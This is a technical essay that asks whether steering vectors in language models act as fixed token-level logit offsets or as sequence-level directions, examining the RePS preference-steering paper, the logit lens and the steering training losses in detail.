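# Whether steering vectors in language models capture sequence-level or token-level directions

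## What is a steering vector, and what would make it token-level or sequence-level?

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal activations during generation to change the text it produces. The model's weights and the prompt stay the same. A suitable vector can make a chat model refuse a harmless request, comply with a harmful one, or bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming.

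Seeing that a steering vector works is easier than working out what it encodes. It might encode a preference for certain words that is the same in every sentence (token-level). Or it might push towards a property of the whole response, such as its topic, tone or structure, with the context determining which words express that property (sequence-level). The distinction matters because *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that vectors trained on preferences between whole responses encode "sequence-level" directions. Both terms are loose, and defining them more precisely requires a short account of how a language model chooses its next word.

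### From text to probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the prompt and the response so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A decoding procedure picks one token and appends it, and the model repeats the computation. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product of next-token probabilities (Im and Li, 2025, *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*). A steering vector can influence the response only by changing those probabilities, so even a sequence-level direction acts one token at a time.

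Inside the model, every token position has a hidden state, a list of numbers that the model's layers update in turn. Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, gives typical sizes for a model with seven billion parameters: 32 layers, and 4,096 numbers per hidden state. The hidden state starts out as the token's embedding, a vector that is the same wherever the token occurs. Each layer then applies two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions: it computes a weighted mixture of material from the current position and the ones before it. The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) applies a nonlinear transformation to one position at a time. Neither block replaces the hidden state. Each adds its output to it:

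new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream is a running sum. The hidden state at any depth equals the original embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). By the middle of the network, the state at the word "bank" depends on whether the earlier text mentioned a river or a loan. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, similarly contrasts static embeddings, which ignore context, with contextual ones.

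After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The sum cancels in the ratio between two tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of that ratio, their log-odds, is the difference between their logits.

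### Adding the vector

At a chosen layer, steering replaces the hidden state h with

h → h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, the steering factor, sets how hard it pushes. A negative α pushes the opposite way. The vector is as long as the hidden state and does not change from one prompt to the next.

Researchers find v in several ways. A difference-in-means vector is the average hidden state over texts that show a property minus the average over texts that do not. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, get a refusal vector by subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. With a language-modelling objective, gradient descent adjusts v until the otherwise frozen model gives high probability to each successive token of responses that show the property. A preference objective raises the probability of a preferred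 response relative to a rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training adjusts v to make high-scoring answers more likely. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used this method to get vectors that improve mathematical reasoning.

The vector v can also be added at different positions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists four options from earlier work: every prompt token, only the last prompt token, every generated token, or all tokens. Adding v at every token is common, but "token" here means a position in the text, whereas in "token-level" it means an entry in the vocabulary. Adding v at two hundred positions changes two hundred different hidden states, and the nonlinear blocks that follow can turn it into a different change to the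 logits at each position. It also affects later positions indirectly, because they attend to states that already contain v. Cheng and colleagues add their vectors at every position of the prompt and response, and still find that much of the effect passes through attention and MLP blocks before reaching the output.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* applied difference-in-means vectors to a Gemma model with steering factors of up to 50 when steering only generated tokens, but only up to 3 when steering both prompt and generated tokens. These limits are experimental settings, not measured results, so they are only weak evidence about how the vectors work. Still, a vector that only shifted the logits at its own position would have no effect on the output when added at earlier prompt positions, because no tokens are sampled there. If including those positions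 requires a much smaller factor, the vector is probably acting through attention.

### Three claims under one name

"Token-level" can stand for at least three claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

The geometric claim is that v lies along the vectors the model associates with particular tokens, either their input embeddings or their rows in the unembedding matrix. One can check this without running the model, by computing the cosine similarity between v and each token's vector.

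The functional claim is that v acts as a fixed logit offset, meaning that steering adds αo to the logits in every context, where o is a fixed list of numbers with one entry for each vocabulary token. One can test this by running the model with and without v on many different contexts and comparing how the logits change.

In the behavioural sense, a vector is token-level if the steered output is full of favoured words but lacks any coherent property that those words would normally express. To check this, a person has to read the output or another model has to grade it.

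Truthfulness shows what the functional claim rules out. A truthful model should rank "Yes" above "No" when asked whether Paris is in France, and "No" above "Yes" when asked whether Paris is in Spain. A fixed offset that favours "Yes" shifts the log-odds by the same amount on both questions, so it helps with the first exactly as much as it hurts with the second. A vector that makes both answers more truthful has to act differently in the two contexts. Braun makes the related point that static word embeddings cannot meaningfully represent truthfulness, because a word is not true or false outside a sentence.

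But "sequence-level" suggests coordination as well as context-dependence. A vector's effects are coordinated when the changes at successive tokens add up to one property of the response. A vector that only flipped single "Yes" and "No" answers correctly would show context-dependence without coordination.

### The last layer, where the arithmetic is exact

There is one place where the functional claim holds by construction. Suppose v goes in after the last layer, and leave the final normalisation aside for the moment. All that remains is multiplication by W, which is linear:

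W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

The term Wh gives the model's logits without steering. The term αWv does not contain h, so it is the same for every prompt and every position. A vector added here is therefore a fixed logit offset, whatever its direction and however it was trained.

Its effect can still look different from one context to another. For example, in a vocabulary of three tokens, an offset of (0, 0, 2) raises the third token's logit by 2 and leaves the others unchanged. The table shows this offset in two contexts, one where the model is fairly undecided and one where it strongly favours the first token.

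| Logits before steering | Third token's probability before | Third token's probability after | Log-odds of third against first before | Log-odds of third against first after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 9% | 42% | −2 | 0 |
| (6, 1, 0) | 0.25% | 1.8% | −6 | −4 |

The vector raises the log-odds by exactly 2 in both contexts, so its effect on them does not depend on context. The probability changes greatly in one context and hardly at all in the other, so someone who saw only the probabilities might well conclude that the vector responds to context. A search for fixed offsets therefore has to look at log-odds or, equivalently, at differences between logits.

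Sinii and colleagues found the same effect in a real model. They trained a vector for the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the token it promoted most was "To". The probability of "To" rose mainly at the first generated token, even though they added the same vector at every step. They attribute this to the softmax, which makes the vector's effect on probabilities depend on the logits already present at each step.

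Probabilities can mislead about the direction of an effect as well as its size. If the offset is instead (0, 1, 2) and the starting logits are (2, 1, 0), the second token's probability climbs from about 24% to 33% at α = 1, falls back to about 24% at α = 2, and is below 5% by α = 4. Its log-odds against the first token still rise by 1 for every unit of α. Starting from (6, 1, 0), the same peak comes at α = 3. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves a general version of this for difference-in-means vectors, in a simplified model whose steered logits are W(h + αv) with no further layers. Most tokens' probabilities rise to a single peak and then decline, and the position of the peak varies with the context.

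The theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues describes the token-level case precisely, partly because it defines concepts as non-overlapping sets of vocabulary tokens. They acknowledge that abstract concepts rarely map onto such sets. They report that experiments on eleven language models support their predictions, but a rise and fall in probability does not prove a fixed offset, because a context-dependent vector could produce the same pattern.

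The final normalisation makes this slightly inexact. Barez and colleagues note that, for a given input, most of the operation folds into the neighbouring matrices and leaves a single rescaling factor. But that factor depends on the hidden state, so adding αv changes it. Let a = Wh and o = Wv, and let s and s′ be the rescaling factors without and with steering. The log-odds between tokens i and j then go from s(aᵢ − aⱼ) to s′(aᵢ − aⱼ) + s′α(oᵢ − oⱼ). When αv is small next to h, the two factors nearly agree and the shift is close to sα(oᵢ − oⱼ). Its pattern across tokens stays fixed, while its size varies somewhat with context. When αv is large, the model's original preferences also shrink, so a simple offset describes the effect less accurately.

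### Earlier layers and the logit lens

Researchers mostly steer in the middle of the network, where the identity no longer covers the whole effect. The blocks after the chosen layer now receive a changed input, and their outputs change in response. Leaving normalisation aside again, the total change in the logits is

αWv + W × (the change in the outputs of all later blocks)

The first term is the direct path, in which the residual stream carries v unchanged to the end. This term is a fixed offset, as before. The second term can depend on everything in the context, and any sequence-level effect of v must come from it.

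The logit lens keeps the direct path and discards the rest. It was first used to inspect hidden states, by applying the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix W to the state at an intermediate layer, as though the network ended there, and seeing which tokens score highest. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) compares this calculation with the model's actual output, which differs only in including the updates after the chosen layer. A steering vector v can be read the same way, by multiplying it by W and listing the top tokens; Sinii and colleagues do this without the normalisation. According to *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), the method relies on the residual stream being a sum and on the map from there to the logits being roughly linear.

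The lens therefore shows nearly all of a last-layer vector's effect. For a middle-layer vector, it shows only one of two terms, and the size of the other is unknown until someone runs the model. A list of related words therefore doesn't prove that a middle-layer vector acts as an offset on those words, and a list of unrelated fragments doesn't prove that it encodes something more abstract.

### How the claims come apart

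A vector can satisfy the functional claim without the geometric one. Any direction added at the last layer becomes a fixed offset to the logits, even if it resembles no particular token. Sinii and colleagues' last-layer vector for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, had a highest cosine similarity of 0.12 with any single token, compared with 0.37 for "To" in the Qwen model. Both vectors act directly on the logits, but the Llama vector's effect is less concentrated on any one token.

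The reverse can also happen. Suppose someone takes the unembedding row of the word "bridge" and adds it at an early layer as the steering vector v. By construction, v points in a token's unembedding direction, and the direct path favours "bridge". But later blocks may respond to v by activating whatever the model associates with bridges, more strongly in a travel question than in a line of code. The size of that response can't be predicted from the geometry of v.

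Behaviour is the weakest evidence of the three, because a fixed offset can produce coherent text when the model conditions on its own output. When Sinii and colleagues removed the Qwen vector and appended "To" to each prompt instead, accuracy on mathematics problems rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain, even though the solutions were hundreds of tokens long. An offset that slightly raised the probability of every French word might similarly produce fluent French, since which French word came next would still depend on the model's own predictions.

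Incoherent text is also unreliable evidence of a fixed offset, because it may result from the size of the steering factor α rather than from the vector. When α is very large, h + αv points almost exactly along v, whatever h was. Each block usually normalises its input, so the later blocks receive nearly the same input at every position, and the final logits hardly depend on the prompt. Even a vector with a subtle, context-dependent effect at moderate strength would then make the model repeat much the same few tokens.

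Token-level and sequence-level are better treated as two ends of a range. We can split the shift in log-odds that v causes into its average over many contexts and a remainder that varies with context. A vector is token-level if the remainder is zero, because it then adds a fixed offset to the logits, and sequence-level if the remainder dominates and is coherent across a response. Many vectors may fall in between. A shift can also be constant for a concept but vary for individual tokens. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives, assuming that concepts lie along nearly perpendicular directions, that steering shifts a concept's log-odds in proportion to the steering strength, regardless of the starting state. If the concept is truthfulness, that constant shift has to raise "Yes" after one question and "No" after another.

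The same vector can also be token-level by one test and not by another. Suppose a vector is added at the last layer, its offsets are spread over thousands of tokens, and the resulting text stays on topic. That vector is token-level by the functional test but not by the other two.

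## What was claimed about preference-trained vectors, and on what evidence?

The claim about sequence-level directions comes from an appendix to a paper by Wu and colleagues, released as a preprint in May 2025 and later presented at NeurIPS. Most of the paper is about how well steering vectors perform, and its main result is a new training method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS). The appendix compares RePS vectors with vectors trained on a language-modelling objective. Wu and colleagues write that the results suggest RePS vectors encode sequence-level directions "rather than word-embedding-based directions".

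They word the suggestion cautiously and list the need to better understand why RePS beats language modelling as a limitation. They base the suggestion on generated text and also report three measurements of the vectors themselves.

### The task and the training pairs

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares steering methods directly. Each test pairs an ordinary instruction with an unrelated concept, such as "terms related to apple trees", and the model has to follow the instruction while working the concept into its answer. Prompting, which here means telling the model to include the concept, beat every other method in the paper, and fine-tuning came second.

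Wu and colleagues suspected that methods that edit hidden states lagged because of their training. The trained steering methods in the benchmark had learned to imitate example texts, whereas developers tune chat models on preferences between responses. Wu and colleagues therefore built 72 preference pairs for each concept. Each pair contains an instruction, a preferred response that expresses the concept and a rejected response that simply answers the instruction.

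In one of the printed pairs, the prompt asks for minor houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, and the concept is "terms related to online gambling and casinos". The rejected response is a plain list of ten houses. The preferred response names only four, in a paragraph about Westeros where fortunes flip like cards, House Martell resembles a slot machine and House Tyrell blooms like chips on a roulette table. The two responses differ in format, register and amount of information as well as in vocabulary, so training could fit the vector to any of those differences.

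The three training objectives use this material differently:

- Language modelling uses only the casino paragraph and ignores the list.
- RePS raises the probability of the whole paragraph relative to the list when the vector is added. It also trains the reverse preference, with the vector's direction removed from the hidden states.
- BiPO (Bi-directional Preference Optimization), an older method, also learns from both responses but scores them against the unsteered model. Wu and colleagues suspect that this holds the vector back, because an unsteered model finds casino metaphors in a list of noble houses very unlikely.

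For language modelling and RePS, they multiplied the vector at each training step by a randomly chosen steering factor, which was between 2 and 20 on the Gemma-2 models. They added the vectors at one layer, to every prompt and generated token.

### What the scores show

Wu and colleagues trained vectors for 500 concepts in each of four Gemma-2 settings, and for 100 concepts on two larger Gemma-3 models. They tested each concept on ten new instructions. On Gemma-2, they tried fourteen steering factors from 2 to 50. They used five of the instructions to choose the best factor and the other five to compute the score.

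A judge model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so one low grade pulls it down sharply. Grades of 2, 2 and 0.5 give a score of 1.0, although their ordinary average is 1.5.

| Model and layer | Prompting | BiPO vector | Language-modelling vector | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
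| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.199 | 0.663 | 0.756 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.173 | 0.568 | 0.606 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.217 | 0.788 | 0.892 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.179 | 0.580 | 0.624 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 1.486 | not tested | 1.219 | 1.230 |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | 1.547 | not tested | 1.228 | 1.269 |

The Gemma-3 scores are not comparable with the others because those models could generate up to 768 tokens instead of 128 and used improved training data.

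RePS beats language modelling in all six settings, by between 0.011 and 0.104, but it beats prompting in only one. Wu and colleagues used a single random seed throughout. When they repeated two settings three times each, the best steering scores differed by up to 0.05, which is larger than four of the six leads over language modelling. The advantage over language modelling is probably still real, though small on the larger models, because RePS leads in every setting and an average over hundreds of concepts may well be steadier than those repeats.

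BiPO's results make it hard to generalise about preference training. It used the same training pairs as RePS but scored less than a third as high as language modelling. The reference model may be the cause, as Wu and colleagues think, but they also trained the BiPO vectors at a fixed factor of 1, which could also have lowered the score.

That difference could matter a great deal. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li et al., 2026) lists an earlier result in which a language-modelling vector trained at a fixed factor of 1 scored 0.072 on the Gemma-2-2B layer-10 set. The version with sampled factors scored 0.663 on the same set. The two scores come from different papers with different tuning, but the gap between them is about six times RePS's lead over language modelling on that set. The comparison between BiPO and RePS therefore mixes the effect of the objective with the effect of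 the training strength. The appendix does not examine BiPO vectors, so its suggestion applies to RePS, not to preference training in general.

The scores can't show whether a vector is token-level or sequence-level, because a judge could give full marks for the concept both to an answer with scattered casino words and to one organised around gambling throughout. Several of the concepts named in the paper are explicitly about "terms", so the benchmark partly rewards vocabulary.

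A smaller experiment comes closer to testing whether the vectors capture sequence-level or token-level directions. Wu and colleagues wrote twenty rules about the form of a response, such as using emojis, writing in Spanish or using only the passive voice. They then tested whether applying a vector with a negative factor could stop the model from following a rule in the prompt. On Gemma-3-12B, the vectors worked well against emojis, exclamation marks and responses in a particular language, but less well against the passive voice, the past tense and double line breaks between paragraphs.

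The vectors did poorly on double line breaks, which are about as token-like as a property of text can be, so this is not simply a split between single tokens and patterns that span several words. The grading may explain part of the result, because the checking programs count a single passive verb, past-tense verb or paragraph break as a complete failure but grade emojis and exclamation marks by number. Wu and colleagues also suggest that rules that depart further from the model's usual output give the vector more to learn from.

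### Two texts at a steering factor of 40

The direct evidence for the sequence-level suggestion is the model's output under very strong steering. Wu and colleagues report that RePS vectors tend to produce coherent phrases or sentence fragments at that strength, while language-modelling vectors tend to produce repeated tokens or very short phrases. They print one pair of samples, both at α = 40, for an instruction about which herbs one can dry and the concept "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences".

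Neither text mentions herbs. The RePS text contains phrases such as "a joyous gathering that brings delight", along with broken grammar and the invented verb "savates". The language-modelling text is mostly disconnected words and commas, as in "delightful, delightful is, joyous joyful".

The two texts clearly differ, but the difference doesn't match the proposed explanation very well. If the language-modelling vector pushed towards the embeddings of cheerful words, its text should be full of them, but the most conspicuous repetition is "is", which occurs thirteen times, while "delightful" occurs four times. The RePS text repeats its cheerful words at least as much, with "delight" and "moments" occurring five times each. It differs in that neighbouring words still fit together grammatically, which shows coordination within phrases but not across a whole response.

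Wu and colleagues write that the pattern holds for all concepts, but they do not report how often it occurred or any measure of repetition for comparing the two objectives across concepts.

The steering strength is a bigger problem. Wu and colleagues do not name the model that wrote the samples, but they describe the factor as too high. That fits Gemma-2, where training factors stopped at 20, but not Gemma-3, where they ranged from 20 to 200. If the samples come from Gemma-2, both vectors were applied at twice the largest factor used in training.

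The learned vectors had lengths of about 20 to 30, and Wu and colleagues chose the training factors so that the product of factor and length would roughly match the size of a typical hidden state. For a rough calculation, suppose a vector has length 25 and two hidden states of length 500 are perpendicular to it and to each other. Adding the vector at a factor of α = 20 moves both states 500 units in the same direction and raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.5. At α = 40 it rises to 0.8. Very large factors cause a loss of context by making hidden states more alike in this way, so poor text at α = 40 is weak evidence of what the vector does at a normal strength.

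The same α can also change the hidden states by different amounts if the vectors differ in length. At α = 40, the two hidden states in this example would have a similarity of 0.72 with a vector of length 20 and 0.85 with one of length 30. The paper gives one range of lengths for all its training runs and doesn't separate them by objective. If the language-modelling vector was longer, its text may have broken down sooner because the vector changed the hidden states more. If it was shorter, the samples understate the difference between the objectives.

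The two kinds of vector also received different amounts of training. Wu and colleagues searched for the best settings for each objective separately, which is a reasonable way to compare their best scores. On Gemma-2-2B, the search chose 18 passes through the data in batches of 6 for RePS, and 6 passes in batches of 12 for language modelling. If both used the same 72 examples, the RePS vector received 216 updates and the language-modelling vector 36. A vector with six times as many updates may hold up better under strong steering whatever its objective. On Gemma-3-12B, RePS had fewer passes than language modelling, 12 compared with 18, with the same batch size and learning rate. Samples from that model would help test this explanation.

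Wu and colleagues note that the judge's fluency grades follow similar trends for both kinds of vector as the steering factor rises, which is hard to square with the samples. They conclude that the vectors fail in different ways at high factors. This is possible, since a scale from 0 to 2 may be too coarse to separate broken phrases from loose words. But the plot they cite covers the Gemma-3 models, where a factor of 40 is near the bottom of the range. So either the grades and the samples come from different models, or the samples come from a Gemma-3 model and 40 was not an extreme factor. The grades don't confirm in either case that one kind of vector keeps text more coherent.

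### Direction and logit lens

The other three analyses look at the vectors directly, without generating text. Two of them find the vectors alike.

For each concept, Wu and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the RePS vector and the language-modelling vector. They describe the similarities as high, so training on preferences and training on text evidently led to much the same direction. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so differences in steering strength don't affect the comparison. High values are also unlikely to arise by chance, because a hidden state in a two-billion-parameter model has roughly 2,000 dimensions, and two unrelated directions in a space that large usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

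Vectors with high cosine similarity can still differ in their effects. For example, if two vectors of equal length have a cosine of 0.9, the part of one that is perpendicular to the other is 44% as long as either vector. At strong steering factors, that part is a large change to the hidden state, and later layers might respond quite differently as a result. The RePS vector could therefore contain a sequence-level component that the language-modelling vector lacks. Showing this would require isolating the part of the RePS vector that is missing from the language-modelling vector and measuring what it does.

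Wu and colleagues used the logit lens to compare the highest- and lowest-ranked tokens for vectors trained with language modelling and with RePS at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and found similar behaviour for the two objectives. Of their four analyses, this is the closest to a direct test of whether a vector points towards particular words. If language-modelling vectors followed word embeddings and RePS vectors did not, the two sets of rankings should differ.

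A difference could still arise in the attention and MLP blocks after layer 20, which the lens leaves out, or in a part of the vector that barely affects the top and bottom of the ranking. Cheng and colleagues later traced vectors of the same two kinds through those blocks.

### Detecting a concept and writing about it

The fourth analysis does separate the two objectives. Wu and colleagues used the vectors to detect whether an input text contains a concept. This is usually done by measuring how far the text's hidden states point along the vector and treating a high value as a sign of the concept. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The language-modelling vectors were the better detectors when averaged over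 all concepts on the Gemma-2 models.

Wu and colleagues are less cautious here, writing that the result validates their hypothesis that language modelling gives better directions for detecting "low-level semantics encoded in embeddings". The measurement's strengths are that it covers every concept, doesn't depend on α or the length of the vectors, and shows a difference where the cosines and the logit lens showed similarity.

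Even so, it doesn't show that the language-modelling vectors follow embeddings. The hidden states come from layer 10 or later, where each position already contains information from the surrounding text. A direction could detect gambling there by matching the word "roulette", or by responding to a passage about risking money that contains no casino words. Either would raise the AUROC. Testing on texts that express a concept without its usual vocabulary could distinguish the two cases.

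Detecting a concept is also different from making a model write about it. Suppose that texts about casinos raise the first number in a hidden state, but later layers produce casino language when the second number rises. A vector along the first number would detect casino texts perfectly but have no effect on the output. Steering the model would require a vector along the second number, even though that vector would detect nothing. The separation is less clear-cut in real models, but it still appears in the benchmark results. The *AxBench* paper found that methods such as difference-in-means were the best at detecting concepts. However, difference-in-means vectors scored only 0.297 for steering on the Gemma-2-2B layer-10 set, less than half the score of either language modelling or RePS.

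Difference-in-means vectors detect concepts well even though their construction doesn't tie them to single words, so good detection is weak evidence for a word-level direction. The AUROC result does show that the two objectives produce measurably different vectors, and any account of what RePS adds will have to explain why its vectors detect concepts less well.

### What later work adds

Neither the abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings nor the conference poster mentions sequence-level directions. Wu's July 2025 blog post, *On representation steering*, presents RePS as a concept-suppression method that resists being overridden by prompts, and does not repeat the suggestion either. All three texts are short and focus on performance, so the omission is not evidence that the group changed its mind, but it is consistent with the minor place the suggestion had in the preprint.

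The work by Bao and colleagues comes closest to a replication. They trained vectors with a language-modelling objective and with SimPO, the preference objective on which RePS builds. They also followed the original procedure on Qwen2.5-32B, a model from a different family, and obtained steering scores of 0.798 for language modelling and 0.947 for RePS over 100 concepts. The advantage in steering scores therefore extends beyond the Gemma models.

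They then changed how the strength of the vector was set. In the original procedure, training uses randomly sampled factors, and the experimenter picks the best factor for each vector afterwards. Bao and colleagues let training adjust the factor together with the direction. This helped language modelling more than it helped preference training:

| Model and layer | RePS lead over language modelling, original procedure | Preference lead over language modelling, learned factor |
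|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.093 | 0.033 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.104 | 0.065 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, layer 32 | 0.149 | 0.063 |

Roughly 40% to 65% of the lead disappears, so much of the preference objective's apparent advantage came from how the two procedures handled steering strength. The remaining lead could reflect a better direction at either the sequence level or the token level.

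Bao and colleagues also measured how much the vectors disturb other abilities. On a short version of the GSM8K arithmetic test, Gemma-2-2B scored 79.0% without steering, 10.7% with language-modelling vectors and 5.6% with preference-trained ones. The corresponding scores for Gemma-2-9B were 93.0%, 8.6% and 4.2%. The preference-trained vectors were somewhat better at getting the concept into the answers but reduced arithmetic accuracy more, as one would expect if they simply steered more strongly. A vector attuned to the whole response might have been expected to add the concept with less disruption to the task. On Qwen2.5-32B, the two kinds reduced accuracy by about the same amount.

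Bao and colleagues' most relevant result for the sequence-level question concerns vectors trained with language modelling alone. They added these vectors to only four prompt tokens and no generated tokens. On the Gemma-2-2B layer-10 set, the vectors scored 0.758, practically the same as the 0.756 that Wu and colleagues had reported for RePS vectors added everywhere. Apart from the first generated token, which the model predicts from the end of the prompt, the concept could reach the response only through attention to the altered prompt.

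Bao and colleagues find that vectors trained for the prompt alone point in different directions from vectors trained for every position and work by a different mechanism, so their result doesn't show what the language-modelling vectors in the RePS paper encode. It is still evidence that a language-modelling objective can do more than push the model directly towards particular words.

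## Does a loss on whole responses force a sequence-level direction?

A vector trained with a preference objective need not encode properties of complete responses, even though the objective compares complete responses. The language-modelling objective also covers every token of a complete response, and under either objective, a vector added after the last layer can only raise the probability of some tokens relative to others. The losses and their gradients show what preference training adds.

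### The losses

All the losses use the same quantity. Let ℓ(y, u) be the log-probability of a whole response y to a given prompt when the vector u is added to the model's hidden states:

ℓ(y, u) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; u)

The sum runs over the tokens of the response. At each one, the model's input is the earlier tokens of the training text, not tokens it has generated. Setting u = 0 gives the unsteered model. The preferred response y⁺ has n⁺ tokens, and the rejected response y⁻ has n⁻.

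The language-modelling loss, as Wu and colleagues use it, involves only the preferred response:

loss = −ℓ(y⁺, αv)

Preference losses pass a comparison of the two responses through the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss −log σ(z) is close to zero when z is large and positive, and close to −z when z is large and negative. DPO, which Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, analyse for fine-tuned models, compares how far each response has moved from a frozen reference copy:

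loss = −log σ(β × {[ℓ(y⁺) − ℓ_ref(y⁺)] − [ℓ(y⁻) − ℓ_ref(y⁻)]})

The constant β controls how far training moves the model from the reference.

BiPO adapts this loss to steering vectors. Cao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, replace the fine-tuned model with the original model plus v, and use the same model without v as the reference. They also multiply v by a random sign d, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

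loss = −log σ(dβM)

M = [ℓ(y⁺, dv) − ℓ(y⁺, 0)] − [ℓ(y⁻, dv) − ℓ(y⁻, 0)]

M is the preferred response's gain minus the rejected response's. When d = −1, training subtracts the vector and rewards a gain for the rejected response, so that −v produces the opposite behaviour.

Cao and colleagues trained on complete responses for a practical reason. Earlier vectors came from hidden states at a single answer letter, "A" or "B", after a multiple-choice question. In one of their examples, the model receives the answer "A", which means secretly keeping some buried gold, and continues the text with a wealth-seeking vector added. It writes that it cannot recommend keeping the gold. The hidden state at the letter evidently predicted poorly what the model would write next. That is a good argument for training on full text, but the language-modelling loss also trains on full text.

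RePS drops the subtraction of reference log-probabilities and divides each response's log-probability by its length:

Δ⁺ = (β⁺/n⁺) ℓ(y⁺, αv) − (1/n⁻) ℓ(y⁻, αv)

β⁺ = max(ℓ(y⁻, 0) − ℓ(y⁺, 0), 1)

The weight β⁺ is large when the unsteered model assigns a much lower probability to the preferred response than to the rejected one. Because β⁺ depends on the unsteered model, the method is only partly "reference-free."

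A second term, for suppression, trains the reverse preference. It removes v's direction only from hidden states that point along it:

h → h − max(h·v, 0) v/‖v‖²

Writing ℓ₀ for log-probabilities after the removal, the term and the full loss are:

Δ⁻ = (β⁻/n⁻) ℓ₀(y⁻) − (1/n⁺) ℓ₀(y⁺)

β⁻ = max(ℓ(y⁺, 0) − ℓ(y⁻, 0), 1)

loss = −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

### One pair of responses

Suppose a preferred response has 20 tokens, a rejected one has 30, and the model gives them these invented log-probabilities:

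| Condition | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | −60 | −45 |
| v added | −50 | −48 |
| v subtracted | −66 | −44 |
| Direction of v removed | −64 | −45 |

For BiPO with d = +1, the preferred response has gained 10 and the rejected one has lost 3, so M = 13. With β = 0.1, the loss is −log σ(1.3), or about 0.24. Before training, v was zero, so M was zero and the loss was 0.69. With d = −1, M is −6 − 1 = −7, so dβM is 0.7 and the loss is 0.40.

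BiPO's loss for adding the vector has fallen by about two thirds, but the steered model still assigns the rejected response about seven times the probability of the preferred one (log-probabilities of −48 and −50). This can happen because the loss measures how much steering raises the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's, and the preferred response was much less likely under the unsteered model.

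RePS treats the same pair very differently. The weight β⁺ is −45 − (−60) = 15, which gives

Δ⁺ = 15 × (−50/20) − (−48/30) = −37.5 + 1.6 = −35.9

and a loss of about 35.9. For the suppression term, β⁻ is 1 and Δ⁻ = −1.5 + 3.2 = 1.7, which adds only 0.17.

In this example, almost all of Δ⁺ comes from the preferred response. If the rejected response's probability stayed the same, the model would have to give each preferred token a probability of about 90% to raise Δ⁺ to zero. Until the model gets close to 90%, the positive half of RePS behaves much like language modelling on the preferred response, with a small correction for the rejected one.

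Large weights should be common, because Wu and colleagues designed RePS for responses to which the unsteered model assigns very low probability. This assumes that their code follows the printed formula, in which β⁺ uses whole-response log-probabilities. If the code used per-token averages instead, the weight here would be 1.5 and the rejected response would count for much more. If the code does match the formula, the large weights would help explain why RePS and language modelling produced vectors with high cosine similarity.

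### The gradient for the vector

Training changes v step by step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, so the gradient shows what each loss rewards.

Let zₜ be the final hidden state from which the model predicts token yₜ, after normalisation, and let w[k] be the row of the unembedding matrix for token k. The log-probability of the actual token is

log p(yₜ) = w[yₜ]·zₜ − log Σₖ exp(w[k]·zₜ)

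and its gradient with respect to zₜ is

w[yₜ] − w̄ₜ, where w̄ₜ = Σₖ pₜ(k) w[k]

Here pₜ(k) is the model's probability for token k at that position, so w̄ₜ is the average of the rows, weighted by these probabilities. Suppose the model gives "swords" 70%, "coins" 20% and "cards" 10%, and the training text has "cards". The gradient is then 0.9 w[cards] − 0.7 w[swords] − 0.2 w[coins]. If the model had given "cards" 99%, the gradient would be close to zero.

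The steering vector usually goes in at an earlier layer, so this gradient has to pass back through the later ones. The Jacobian Jₜ is the matrix that describes how zₜ responds to a small change in the added vector. It includes changes that travel through attention from earlier positions, in the prompt as well as in the response. Multiplying by its transpose carries the gradient back, and adding up the tokens gives the gradient for a whole response:

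G(y) = Σₜ Jₜᵀ (w[yₜ] − w̄ₜ)

Apart from the steering factor α, which multiplies the expressions for language modelling and RePS, each loss moves v as follows:

| Loss | Direction in which one example moves v |
|---|---|
| Language modelling | G(y⁺) |
| BiPO | β(1 − σ(dβM)) × [G(y⁺) − G(y⁻)] |
| RePS, with v added | (1 − σ(Δ⁺)) × [(β⁺/n⁺) G(y⁺) − (1/n⁻) G(y⁻)] |

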